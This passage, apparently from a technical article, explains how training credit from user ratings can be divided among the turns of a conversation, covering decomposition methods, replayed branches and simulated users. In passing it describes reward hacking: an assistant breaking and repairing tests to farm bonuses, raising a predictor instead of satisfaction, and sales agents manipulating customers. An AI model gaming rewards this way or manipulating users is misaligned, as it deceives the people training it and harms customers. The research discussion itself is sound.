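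The new model's predictions correlated at 0.70 with users' ratings, compared with 0.63 for an earlier model that averaged the predicted turn ratings. The margins of error overlap, and the two models differed in other ways too, so unequal weighting may not explain the improvement. In a sample conversation of twelve turns, the new model gave failed turns slightly more weight than successful ones. The learned weights ranged from 0.073 to 0.090, while equal weighting would have given each turn 0.083. The spread would probably be wider if the worst moment dominated users' judgments as strongly as the peak-end rule implies.

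### Asking about each turn

A developer could ask users to rate every turn instead of dividing a session rating among the turns. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings of this kind from 115 paid participants, many of them students, who planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with a Chinese-language assistant. After each conversation, the participants scored every reply from 1 to 5. They rated 8,060 replies in 1,833 conversations and gave 84% of the replies a 4 or a 5.

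The researchers tested how well a language model could predict these scores. When the model judged replies without knowing anything about the user, its scores had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the user's own, depending on the instructions. The correlation rose to 0.36 when the model had a summary of how the same person had rated replies on other kinds of tasks and its scores were adjusted to match that person's usual range.

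Much of that improvement may come from knowing how generous a rater someone is. A simpler method, which found a similar turn in the user's history and copied its score, reached 0.33 without assessing the new reply. But copying scores was much worse than the model at finding the replies that users disliked, so the model had learned something beyond each person's rating habits. Most of these tests used a small model. On a subset of 20 users, a stronger model reached 0.42, compared with 0.34 for the small one.

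Outside judges did no better with whole sessions. On a separate set of 584 rated sessions, the best method Wang and colleagues tried had a correlation of 0.28 with users' ratings. This lower figure doesn't show that session ratings are inherently harder to predict, because the sessions came from different people and the data lacked user profiles. Neither dataset shows how closely a user's turn ratings match the same user's rating of the whole session.

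How much users and judges disagree depends partly on the task. Bodigutla and colleagues report that in earlier studies, expert ratings of Alexa's turns correlated at 0.8 or higher with users' own turn ratings. An outsider can usually tell whether Alexa played the right song, but would find it harder to judge whether a stranger would have liked a more detailed travel plan.

Even separate ratings for every turn don't reliably measure how much each reply contributed to the result. The participants rated the replies after the conversation was over, so they knew how it had ended when they judged the earlier turns. They had not yet cooked the meal or taken the trip, and might have rated the replies differently afterward. A user may also be happy with a reply that didn't improve the result, or annoyed by a question that made the final plan much better.

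### Who rates, and what silence means

People who give feedback may differ from those who don't, even when almost everyone takes part. Redelmeier and colleagues approached 733 patients for the colonoscopy trial, and the 51 who declined were older on average than those who took part (62 versus 57) and less likely to have a college education (40% versus 60%). Ratings of AI systems usually come from a much smaller share of users, so they could be far more biased. At Meta, for example, users give a heart to one reply in a thousand.

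Suppose 700 of 1,000 sessions please the user and 300 don't. The share of positive ratings depends heavily on who bothers to respond:

| Pleased users who rate | Displeased users who rate | Ratings received | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 14 up, 30 down | 32% |
| 10% | 2% | 70 up, 6 down | 92% |

The true figure is 70% in both cases. A developer can still compare two versions of the model if users' response habits stay the same. The comparison fails if one version changes who responds, for example by asking for a rating whenever a task seems to have gone well.

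A missing rating is even harder to interpret. Among users who gave no rating, 72% were pleased in the first case and 68% in the second. Both figures are close to the 70% the developer would have guessed without looking at the feedback, so when few people respond, the developer can learn almost nothing about a particular session from a missing rating.

Developers sometimes fill the gap by having annotators interpret what users did. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (Kachuee, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) used about 891,000 Alexa sessions in which annotators had marked one turn as satisfying or dissatisfying. In one example, a user asks Alexa to turn on the television, Alexa asks whether the user means the one in the living room, and the user says yes. The annotation counts Alexa's question as satisfying because no further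 request follows. The user may have been satisfied, but could also have given up and used the remote control.

In this dataset, satisfying turns outnumbered dissatisfying ones by more than 20 to 1. The ratio was about 5 to 1 in the data that Wang and colleagues used, where users had to score every reply themselves. The gap could come from the tasks, because planning a trip is harder than turning on a television. It could also arise if the annotators were too generous, for example by often mistaking resignation for satisfaction.

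### Feeling faster

Even if every user rated honestly, we couldn't tell from the ratings alone whether the assistant had helped. The salon owner was satisfied when she gave her thumbs-up, but she was wrong about the code, and nothing on her screen could have shown her that.

People can also misjudge results they are in a good position to notice. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

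At those rates, a task that needed 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it. A programmer who believed AI had saved 20% would have thought the same task needed about 149 minutes without it. The error may have arisen because nobody did the same task both ways, so the programmers had to imagine the comparison. That is more likely than duration neglect, because the researchers asked about time directly. Using AI may also have made the work feel easier, which is a benefit separate from speed.

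The slowdown result is out of date. METR began a larger study later in 2025 and described it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who returned from the first study finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. The missing tasks were therefore likely to be ones where AI would have helped most.

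## How can one score for a whole conversation be divided among its turns?

Ratings are flawed, but a single rating is often all a developer gets from a long session. Return decomposition splits it into turn scores, on the condition that they add up to the whole:

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Here *R* is the session's score, *T* is the number of turns and *r*ₜ is the score of turn *t*. Training can then weight each turn by its own score, instead of weighting all turns equally as uniform credit does. Many splits meet the condition that the turn scores add up to *R*. If the salon owner rates her four-turn session 5 out of 5, each turn could get 1.25, or the friendly summary could get 5 and the other turns 0. The methods below differ in how they choose among the possible splits.

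Most of the early methods for dividing a score come from research on video games and simulated robots, where the total is often a sum of what each step contributed. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, give the examples of the distance a robot runs and the number of products a factory makes in a given time. A satisfaction rating isn't a sum under the peak-end rule, by which people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end.

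### Equal shares

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, give every step an equal share of its session's score, a split they call "non-committal". Their method, Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), then averages over sessions, so an action in a given situation receives the mean score of all the sessions in which it occurred. As with uniform credit, errors can cancel out over many sessions. IRCR updates the averages as the learner gains experience.

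In one test, a learner moved around a 50-by-50 grid and found out only after 150 moves how far it had ended up from its goal. After 15,000 attempts, the averaged scores favoured sensible moves along the route to the goal. These averages were based on plenty of data, because the attempts added up to 2.25 million moves, or about 900 per square on average.

Conversations offer far less repetition. In the four booking-page sessions described earlier, averaging gives the flawed plan 3.5 and the sound plan 2.5, so IRCR would give the flawed plan more credit, as uniform credit did. Thousands of similar sessions would remove this accidental gap, but only if the method could group differently worded plans of the same kind. When situations never repeat exactly, IRCR is very close to uniform credit, because it gives each step the score of the one session it came from and relies on a neural network to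 generalize.

### Fitting the totals

Regression makes better use of the differences between sessions. Suppose two sessions are alike except that one includes a clarifying question, and users rate them 4 and 3.5. A score of +0.5 for the question would explain the difference. Given many sessions, a model can search for the turn scores that best reproduce all the totals, by minimizing the average of

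$$\left(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r_t\right)^2$$

where *r̂*ₜ is the model's score for turn *t*. If the ratings really are sums and the data are varied enough, the fitted scores should approach the true ones.

However, each session has only one total but many unknown scores. If every session with a plan also contains code, the data determine only the sum of the two scores, so any division between them fits equally well. Ren and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed" for this reason, and warn that some solutions fit the totals but provide little useful guidance for training. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) mentions an extension that scores whole stretches of a session, so that a question and the resulting plan could share a score, but this adds more unknowns.

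Processing every turn of a long session at once takes a lot of computation, so Ren and colleagues proposed randomized return decomposition. Their method picks *K* turns at random from a session of *T* turns, multiplies the sum of their scores by *T*/*K*, and trains the model so that the result matches the session's total. If it picks 10 turns out of 60, for example, it multiplies the sum by six.

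This shortcut has a side effect. Different subsets give the same estimate only if all the turns have equal scores, so the method penalizes uneven splits. For a single session the penalty is

$$\frac{T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}{K}\left(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)$$

where Var(*r̂*) is the variance of the turn scores. Consider two ways of splitting a total of 1.6 over four turns. Both reproduce the total exactly, but they receive different penalties:

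| Turns in each subset | Penalty for 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | Penalty for −0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The method amounts to equal shares with one turn per subset and to ordinary regression with all the turns. In between, it tends to produce smooth splits, which Ren and colleagues found crucial to good results on simulated robots. But that tendency isn't evidence that a particular session's score should be split smoothly, and in the salon owner's case a single turn caused most of the harm.

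### Following a forecast

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), an older method, trains a network to predict, after every step, the session's final score. Each step's credit is the change in that prediction. Suppose the network predicts a rating of 3.0 when the salon owner makes her request, and she eventually gives a 5.

| Turn | Prediction before | Prediction after | Credit | This credit plus all later ones |
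|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 | +2.0 |
| Flawed plan | 2.8 | 3.4 | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| Code | 3.4 | 4.0 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| Friendly summary | 4.0 | 4.6 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Correction to the actual rating | 4.6 | 5.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The credits for the four turns add up to 4.6 − 3.0 = 1.6, because each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once. The correction accounts for the network's prediction error. Without it, the credits would total 1.6 even if the owner had given the session a 1, and the assistant would learn to raise the network's predictions instead of the owner's satisfaction.

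The useful question gets a penalty here, and the flawed plan gets a reward. The network may have learned that sessions with early questions tend to end badly, because assistants ask more questions when requests are vague. If it can't recognize a vague request directly, the network treats the question as the first sign of a difficult job. The benefit of asking appears one turn later, when the owner's answer makes a better plan possible, and the plan gets the credit. A better network could avoid this error because its prediction would rise as soon as the assistant asked a question that usually leads to a better plan.

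Better prediction still wouldn't correct the credit given to the flawed plan. A plan with sound date handling would also have raised the predicted rating by 0.6, because the owner couldn't see the difference that day. The +0.6 means only that a good rating looked more likely once there was a plan.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues discuss two further problems. One is "explaining away", in which the network predicts the score from a late state and ignores the earlier actions that produced it. For instance, if the salon owner writes "perfect, thanks" after seeing the code, the prediction could stay flat until that message and then jump, so the turns that made the code possible would get no credit. To prevent this, the researchers give the network the changes between successive states as input. The other problem is that random errors in the predictions get counted as credit, even for steps that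 changed nothing. The researchers reduce these errors by using a network with a memory, whose predictions tend to stay the same until something important happens.

On three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods, and its lead grew with the delay. Its results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. It learned faster than the comparison method in 32 games and reached a higher final score in 29, but chance could easily produce a 29 to 23 split. The gains were clearer in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards.

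### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Inaccurate predictions do less damage if training adds the credits of all later turns to each turn's own. In the last column of the table, the question gets +2.0 instead of −0.2. The +2.0 is the actual rating minus the prediction made before that turn, because the later predictions cancel out. The remaining prediction was made before the assistant acted, so it can't raise one reply's credit relative to another's.

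The drawback is noise, because the signal for the question again includes everything that happened after it. Training each turn on its own credit removes that noise but depends on accurate predictions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing a score along a session doesn't change which policy is best, even if the redistribution is poor. But that result concerns the total over the whole session, so it doesn't apply to a method that uses only each turn's own credit.

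A more general result covers rewards that a developer adds along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which can express how promising the situation is. The extra reward for moving from *s* to the next situation *s′* is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

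where γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 if later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Adding rewards of this form leaves the best policy unchanged.

Suppose a developer gives a coding assistant a bonus of 0.5 whenever failing tests start to pass. The assistant could repeatedly break and repair the tests, collecting 0.5 each time. With a potential that is 0.5 higher when the tests pass, the assistant would also lose 0.5 whenever they start to fail, so it would gain nothing from breaking and repairing them. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a session add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If the developer sets the potential to zero at the end of every session, the sum depends only on the initial potential, and the assistant can't increase it.

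Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that lack this form. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that this form is necessary unless the developer knows more about the task. Without that knowledge, any other change to the original reward, except rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best in some task.

RUDDER's credits fit this form if the potential is the predicted rating and the final correction is included. However, the guarantee is only that the best policy for the original reward remains the best under the shaped reward. If the original reward is a same-day rating that can't reflect the clock error, the shaped reward can't reflect it either. The guarantee also doesn't cover how close a developer will get to the best policy with limited training.

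### Shapley values

The effect of fixing one turn can also depend on other turns. In the earlier example of an assistant that failed a user twice and then apologized, fixing either failure alone did not change the peak-end rating, but fixing both raised it by 1.5.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here, a repair's Shapley value is the change in the rating when that repair is added, averaged over every order in which the repairs could be added. Whichever repair comes first adds nothing, and the second adds 1.5. Each repair comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.75. Zhang notes that Shapley values always add up to the total, give equal credit to equal contributors, and give no credit to a contributor that never makes a difference.

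Computing exact values requires a score for every subset of turns. Four turns have 16 subsets, but 64 turns have about 18 quintillion, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets. A more basic difficulty is that no user has rated a session that contains the code but not the plan. A model has to predict that rating, and the credit can be no more accurate than the prediction.

Even correct Shapley values can mislead an assistant about what to do next. If it repairs only one failure, the user's rating doesn't improve, even though the repair has a Shapley value of 0.75. That value averages the repair's effect over hypothetical orders, so it can differ from the effect of changing one turn in the actual session.

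### What researchers use now

Researchers still use several of these ideas, though often in altered form. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on language models from January 2024 to July 2026. SPA-RL uses a form of RUDDER's difference method, in which a small network estimates progress from 0 to 1 and each step is credited with the increase in that estimate. IGPO credits each turn with the change in the logarithm of the estimated chance of success, so raising the chance from 10% to 20% gets as much credit as raising it from 40% to 80%.

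RED divides a reward model's score among the tokens of an answer by fitting a regression to the reward model's internal activity. SCAR estimates Shapley values for segments of an answer, and SHARP estimates them for several AI agents working together. Many newer methods ask a language model to read the transcript and judge each step, which older reinforcement learning methods could not do directly.

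One recent method, PURE, values a step by the lowest score among the steps still to come rather than by their sum, because a policy can increase a sum by adding safe but useless steps. Suppose four steps score 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, for a sum of 2.7. Adding three useless steps worth 0.8 each would raise the sum to 5.1, but the minimum would still be 0.1. Using the minimum suits a proof, where one error can invalidate everything, better than a casual conversation.

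The survey counts research papers, so it doesn't show which methods companies use in their products. Most of the tests it lists involve mathematics, simulated shopping or other tasks with checkable results. Zhang considers the problem largely unsolved when the outcome is something like user satisfaction.

### Dividing people's ratings of a conversation

Two related papers tested return decomposition on ratings from real people. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations between people that lasted about 31 minutes on average. After each conversation, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt during it.

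Their method, GELI, trains a small language model to score each utterance from the text alone. The scores have to add up to the listener's rating, which the researchers enforce with randomized return decomposition. Each score also has to be close to 1 if software classified the listener's facial expression as positive, and close to 0 otherwise. The researchers then used these scores as the reward to train Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Their use of faces isn't potential-based shaping, so the guarantee from 1999 doesn't apply, and a chatbot could learn to make listeners smile without improving the conversation as a whole.

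The successor, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025), uses OpenAI's o3-mini to divide the score. The model is given the transcript and the final rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, and is told to assign positive, negative or zero scores to one speaker's utterances so that they add up to the rating. In a second version, it is also given written descriptions of the listener's face, gaze and voice. In both versions, a small reward model then learns to predict o3-mini's scores from the text without being given the rating.

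The table combines three results from this paper. The first is the average squared error between the sum of the reward model's scores and the listener's rating. The second is how much higher the scores were for utterances that got a positive facial expression than for the others. The third comes from crowd workers, who read replies from the trained chatbots and marked those that made them want to talk to the chatbot again.

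| Method | Error in the total | Score gap for positive faces | Would talk again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without this training | – | – | 16.3% |
| Always predicting the average rating | 245 | 0 | – |
| Equal shares (IRCR) | 394 | 0.008 | – |
| Changes in prediction (RUDDER) | 286 | 0.003 | – |
| Random subsets | 172 | 0.007 | 2.3% |
| Facial expressions only | 1,546 | 0.256 | 9.3% |
| Random subsets and faces (GELI) | 177 | 0.063 | 23.3% |
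| Language model, text only | 25 | −0.001 | 20.0% |
| Language model, text and listener's reactions | 24 | 0.012 | 21.3% |

Equal shares and RUDDER predicted the totals less accurately than a model that always guessed the average. Random subsets did somewhat better, with a typical error of about 13 points on the 100-point scale. The text-only language model had a typical error of about 5 points.

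That result is surprisingly good for a reward model that uses only text, but there are reasons for some caution. The test set had just 40 conversations, and the researchers trained each reward model only once. The figures for the older methods match those in the 2024 paper to the third decimal place, so the researchers probably reused them. If the test conversations changed between the papers, the comparison is less reliable.

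Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't show that the right utterances got the credit. The text-only model's scores were no higher for utterances that listeners reacted to positively than for the rest. The error is measured only on the total, which doesn't change when a point moves from one utterance to another, so a model could have zero error while giving the entire rating to the opening greeting.

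Facial expressions are also an imperfect test of credit, because people smile out of politeness and a serious question can improve a conversation without making anyone smile. So a gap near zero doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. But the text contains some information about listeners' reactions. When people read the same kind of text and judged whether an utterance would create a positive feeling, their judgments showed a gap of 0.087, though on a different scale.

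Adding the listener's reactions raised the language model's gap to 0.012, barely above the 0.008 for equal shares, and the paper gives no margin of error for either. GELI had a larger gap of 0.063, but that is less impressive given that GELI trained directly on facial expressions.

The crowd workers' judgments are a second reason not to rely on the totals. The random-subsets method had the lowest error of the older methods, but training with it made Llama 2 much worse. The 2024 study found the same pattern, with the share of replies that made people want to talk again falling from 28% to 11%. Lee and colleagues observed that the method's utterance scores varied little and often drifted towards the average, as one would expect from its penalty for uneven splits. Many of the published replies from the chatbot trained this way consist of little more than "totally" and notes such as "nervous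 laugh". Adding facial expressions made the chatbot much better, even though it made the fit to the totals slightly worse.

The text-only language model also improved the chatbot, even though it had no gap. o3-mini may have scored utterances mostly on whether they were good conversation in general, and little on how they influenced this particular listener. In that case, the listener's rating may have contributed almost nothing. Having o3-mini score utterances without the rating would test this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

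The improvement also depended on the kind of conversation. On emotional-support conversations, the share of replies that made people want to talk again rose from 17% to 31% with the text-only version and 40% with the version that used the listener's reactions. However, the share that made sense fell from 92% to 83% and 77%, respectively. On synthetic dialogues, the text-only version did slightly worse than the original Llama 2 at making people want to talk again. In all these tests, the judges rated single replies to existing conversations, not whole sessions with a chatbot.

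Requiring the turns' scores to add up to the rating causes further trouble when the rating is mistaken. Suppose a language model divides the salon owner's 5 among the four turns, detects the clock error and gives the plan −2. The scores for the other three turns must then add up to 7. Correctly penalizing the plan would therefore raise the credit for the other turns, including the friendly summary that left out the untested dates.

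## Can replaying a conversation with a different reply show which turn mattered?

Splitting a rating among turns involves guessing what would have happened if one turn had been different. A more direct test is to go back to that turn, try another reply, let the conversation continue and compare the outcomes. Credits measured this way don't have to add up to the rating, so penalizing the salon's flawed plan would not raise the credit of the friendly summary.

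### Returning to the same point

Zhang proves that, under certain conditions, this comparison is unbiased, meaning its errors average out over many repetitions. The developer has to restore the situation exactly as it was before the reply, including anything the transcript leaves out. From there, both branches need the same policy for later turns, stopping point, scoring method and sources of chance. The average difference in score then estimates the credit of one reply relative to the other.

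To replay a coding assistant's conversation, the developer needs a saved copy of the computer's state as well as the old messages, because the assistant may have changed files or installed software. The model's calculations can also differ slightly when it processes identical text again. Zhang recommends repeating a branch without changing anything to see how much the scores vary.

Researchers can't restore a person to an earlier point in a conversation. The salon owner would remember that the assistant asked about payment, so on a second attempt she would be better informed and probably less patient. Researchers therefore often replace the user with a second language model that plays a person with a particular goal, and they can return this model to any point as often as they like. Zhang's proof still applies, but the credit then measures the reply's effect on the simulated user.

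### How many replays it takes

Suppose a developer replays the salon session from the start. Eight continuations with the clarifying question get an average rating of 4.1, and eight without it get 3.5. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{8}+\frac{1^2}{8}} = 0.5$$

The gap of 0.6 is barely larger than that, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.6. By Lehr's rule, detecting such a gap reliably would require about 44 continuations of each kind. Doing this for every turn of a 64-turn session would require about 5,600 continuations, in which the assistant would generate roughly 180,000 further replies.

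Replaying removes some noise because both branches share the same earlier turns. In the earlier calculation, detecting an effect of 0.5 in a 64-turn session took 4,096 sessions per group. If the developer branches at turn 60, only five turns still vary, so 320 continuations per branch are enough. Branching at the first turn doesn't reduce the number needed, because all 64 turns still vary.

Training doesn't need a firm verdict on every turn, and developers can save money by cutting each continuation short.

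### Looking a few turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply by its expected effect on the next few turns. For a reply *m* after a conversation *h*, the reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[R(h, m, f)\right]$$

where *f* is a simulated continuation and *R* scores the whole conversation. The score combines the quality of the final result with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays the user. The researchers compare several replies at the same point and train the assistant to prefer the one with the higher reward.

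In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides complete code that also deletes common words, which the user didn't want. The other reply asks about the user's requirements. A language model that judged only immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. An automatic test of correctness gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. After two or three more simulated turns, the question scored much higher, because the user's answers had led to correct code.

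The researchers applied this training to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In simulated conversations, the share of its programs that passed their tests rose from 9.3% to 13.0%. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised the share to 11.0%. In a separate comparison on document writing, rewards that covered the next one to three turns worked better than rewards for the immediate reply.

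Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can help real ones. But the other two assistants were the original model and the version with instructions to ask questions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of extra training in general.

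The trained model also asked too many questions. On a question set from another source, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but also in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%. One participant in the user study complained about having to repeat information. Training with a simulated user who never tires of questions would encourage unnecessary ones.

Short continuations also miss late consequences. The simulation would reveal the clock error in the salon's plan only if it included an appointment after the clock change, which the developer would have to think of in advance.

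### Credit without branching

CollabLLM branches from one point at a time. If a developer instead tried four replies at every turn of every branch, a 15-turn conversation would produce more than a billion branches. Some methods avoid this by looking within ordinary conversations for evidence about each turn.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, a method previously called MAPO, train chatbots to give emotional support. A language model tracks three of the simulated user's needs: to feel understood, to receive emotional warmth and to get encouragement to act. Each need is a coordinate, and the origin means that the chatbot has met all three. The immediate reward for a reply is the reduction in distance to the origin:

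$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t, \qquad \phi = \sqrt{x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

For example, if a reply moves the user from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3 and the reward is 2. MICA also sums the rewards from that turn onward, giving less weight to later ones. It compares this sum with the sums at the same turn number in other conversations that began the same way. The final advantage weights this comparison and the immediate reward equally.

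On a simulated test of emotional support, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 15.7 to 58.2. GRPO, which used the same rewards but combined them into one total per conversation, reached only 28.2. A simpler method that used only the immediate rewards reached 50.3. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come simply from scoring turns separately.

But two conversations at turn 6 may be in very different situations. Suppose both start at a distance of 10 and end at 2. After the first reply, one user is at 4 and the other is still at 9. The first conversation makes only 2 more points of progress after that, while the second makes 7. The later replies in the second conversation therefore get more credit, partly because its first reply achieved so little.

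Scores changed little, by at most 2.7 points, when the researchers used different language models as the judge. However, they kept the same simulated user in those comparisons, and none of the tests involved real people seeking support.

The user's next message is another source of evidence. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, 2026) train customer-service agents with a simulated user that attaches a hidden label to each message. Labels such as "confirm" or "reveal" (supplying information the agent asked for) score +1, vague messages score 0, and challenges or requests for clarification score −1. Their method, feedback-aware credit assignment, compares each score with those at the same point in other attempts at the task. It then adds half of the resulting advantage to GRPO's usual advantage for the final outcome.

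The researchers tested whether the content and timing of the labels mattered, using one training run for each condition:

| Signal added to the final outcome | Average success on nine test sets | Success on two telecom sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Label credited to the work just before it | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Labels shifted by one user message | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Random labels | 32.7% | 26.3% |
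| Labels with the sign reversed | 15.1% | 17.1% |

These results suggest that the next message contains information about the work just before it. Over three training runs, the method raised average success by 5.91 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 10.22 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from telecom. On the other seven test sets, its average rose only from 43.7% to 44.0%.

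In telecom tasks, unusually, users follow instructions on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message often shows directly whether the last instruction worked. The salon owner's messages would be less reliable. Her answer to the question about payment would correctly credit that question, but her approval of the plan would also reward the clock error. Real users also don't attach hidden labels to their messages, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their method would work with labels inferred from the text.

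The assistant's own predictions can also show progress. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small models to play Twenty Questions against a simulated user. After each answer, they measured the probability *b* that the model assigned to the secret word. The credit for a question depends on

$$\Delta_t = \log b_t - \log b_{t-1}$$

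which rewards proportional increases in the probability, as IGPO does. The 4-billion-parameter model found the word in 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% when training used only the final result.

The method ignores decreases in probability, so a model whose estimate rises from 1% to 4%, falls back and rises again would be rewarded twice, much like the coding assistant that repeatedly broke and repaired its tests. The researchers limit this with penalties for extra turns and repeated questions.

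Success rates held up when larger models answered the questions, but yes-or-no facts are among the easiest parts of a user to simulate. The method also requires the developer to know the right answer during training. The developer could decide in advance whether a simulated salon owner wants customers to pay when they book, but judging whether she will like the page's design would require specifying her taste too.

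### When good style and the final goal conflict

A reply can be good in itself and still make a good final outcome less likely. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in sales conversations. Its agent gets rewards on each turn for style, length and avoiding repetition. At the end, the agent gets a reward for making the sale and a penalty for breaking rules, such as making false promises.

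If the final rewards vary ten times as much as the turn rewards, the turn rewards have little influence on the sum of the two. When training divides that sum by its standard deviation, the part from the turn rewards has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. Yang and colleagues standardize the advantages from the final rewards and the turn rewards separately before adding them, so that each has a standard deviation of 1.

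In simulated conversations, the agent made a sale 24.4% of the time, compared with 22.9% for one trained with GRPO. Separate standardization explains little of this difference, because the rate was still 24.1% without it. Removing it also slightly reduced repetition between turns, but made compliance with the rules worse. Training on single turns instead of whole conversations lowered the sales rate much more, to 21.6%.

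Giving both goals equal influence leaves open how much each should matter. A sale is also the company's goal, and the customer may regret it. The researchers warn that this kind of training could lead an agent to manipulate customers.

### How closely simulated users match people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all playing customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated users.

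The simulated users were generally more cooperative than people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Many simulated users also gave all the details at once and rarely complained when something went wrong. The best simulated user scored 76.0 on a scale of overall similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

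Simple remedies didn't close the gap. Models trained to imitate users did worse than the best general models. When the researchers instructed one model to imitate behaviour they had observed in people, some patterns in its replies became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users also rated the agent differently from people. GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings for how human the agent seemed and whether they would use it again, but slightly lower ratings for whether it had completed the task. An automatic check of the final database can't replace either kind of user rating. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check.

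In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the simulated user could move an agent's success rate on retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also recruited people in four countries, and among participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so credit assigned from simulated conversations may be least reliable for the people the agent already serves worst.

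On tasks where the agent had failed with the simulated user in all five attempts, it succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. Five failures in a row are often partly bad luck, so more attempts with the same simulated user might have succeeded too.

The sales researchers report a much closer match. They trained their simulated customers on real sales conversations, and simulated and actual sales rates had a correlation of 0.97 across 50 product categories and customer profiles. This suggests that the simulation can predict which products will sell to whom, but credit assignment requires predicting how the same customer would react to two different replies. A simulation could learn that discounts are popular and insurance is not, yet still get those reactions wrong.

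In another test, three sales experts mistook 52% of the real customers for simulated ones and correctly identified only 36% as real. To judge whether they could tell the two apart, we would also need to know how often they labeled simulated customers as simulated.

### Which errors distort credit

Some of these errors matter less for assigning credit than for measuring overall success. If a simulated user rates every conversation half a point too high, the extra half-point cancels out when the developer subtracts one branch's rating from the other's. Errors that affect one reply more than its alternative still distort the comparison.

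In the salon example, the clarifying question raised the simulated rating from 3.5 to 4.1. Suppose 70% of real owners react the same way, but the other 30% find the question annoying and give a 2.0. The average rating with the question is then 0.7 × 4.1 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 3.47, and the question's credit falls from +0.6 to −0.03. Increasing the number of simulated continuations from 44 to 44,000 would not correct this error, and would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

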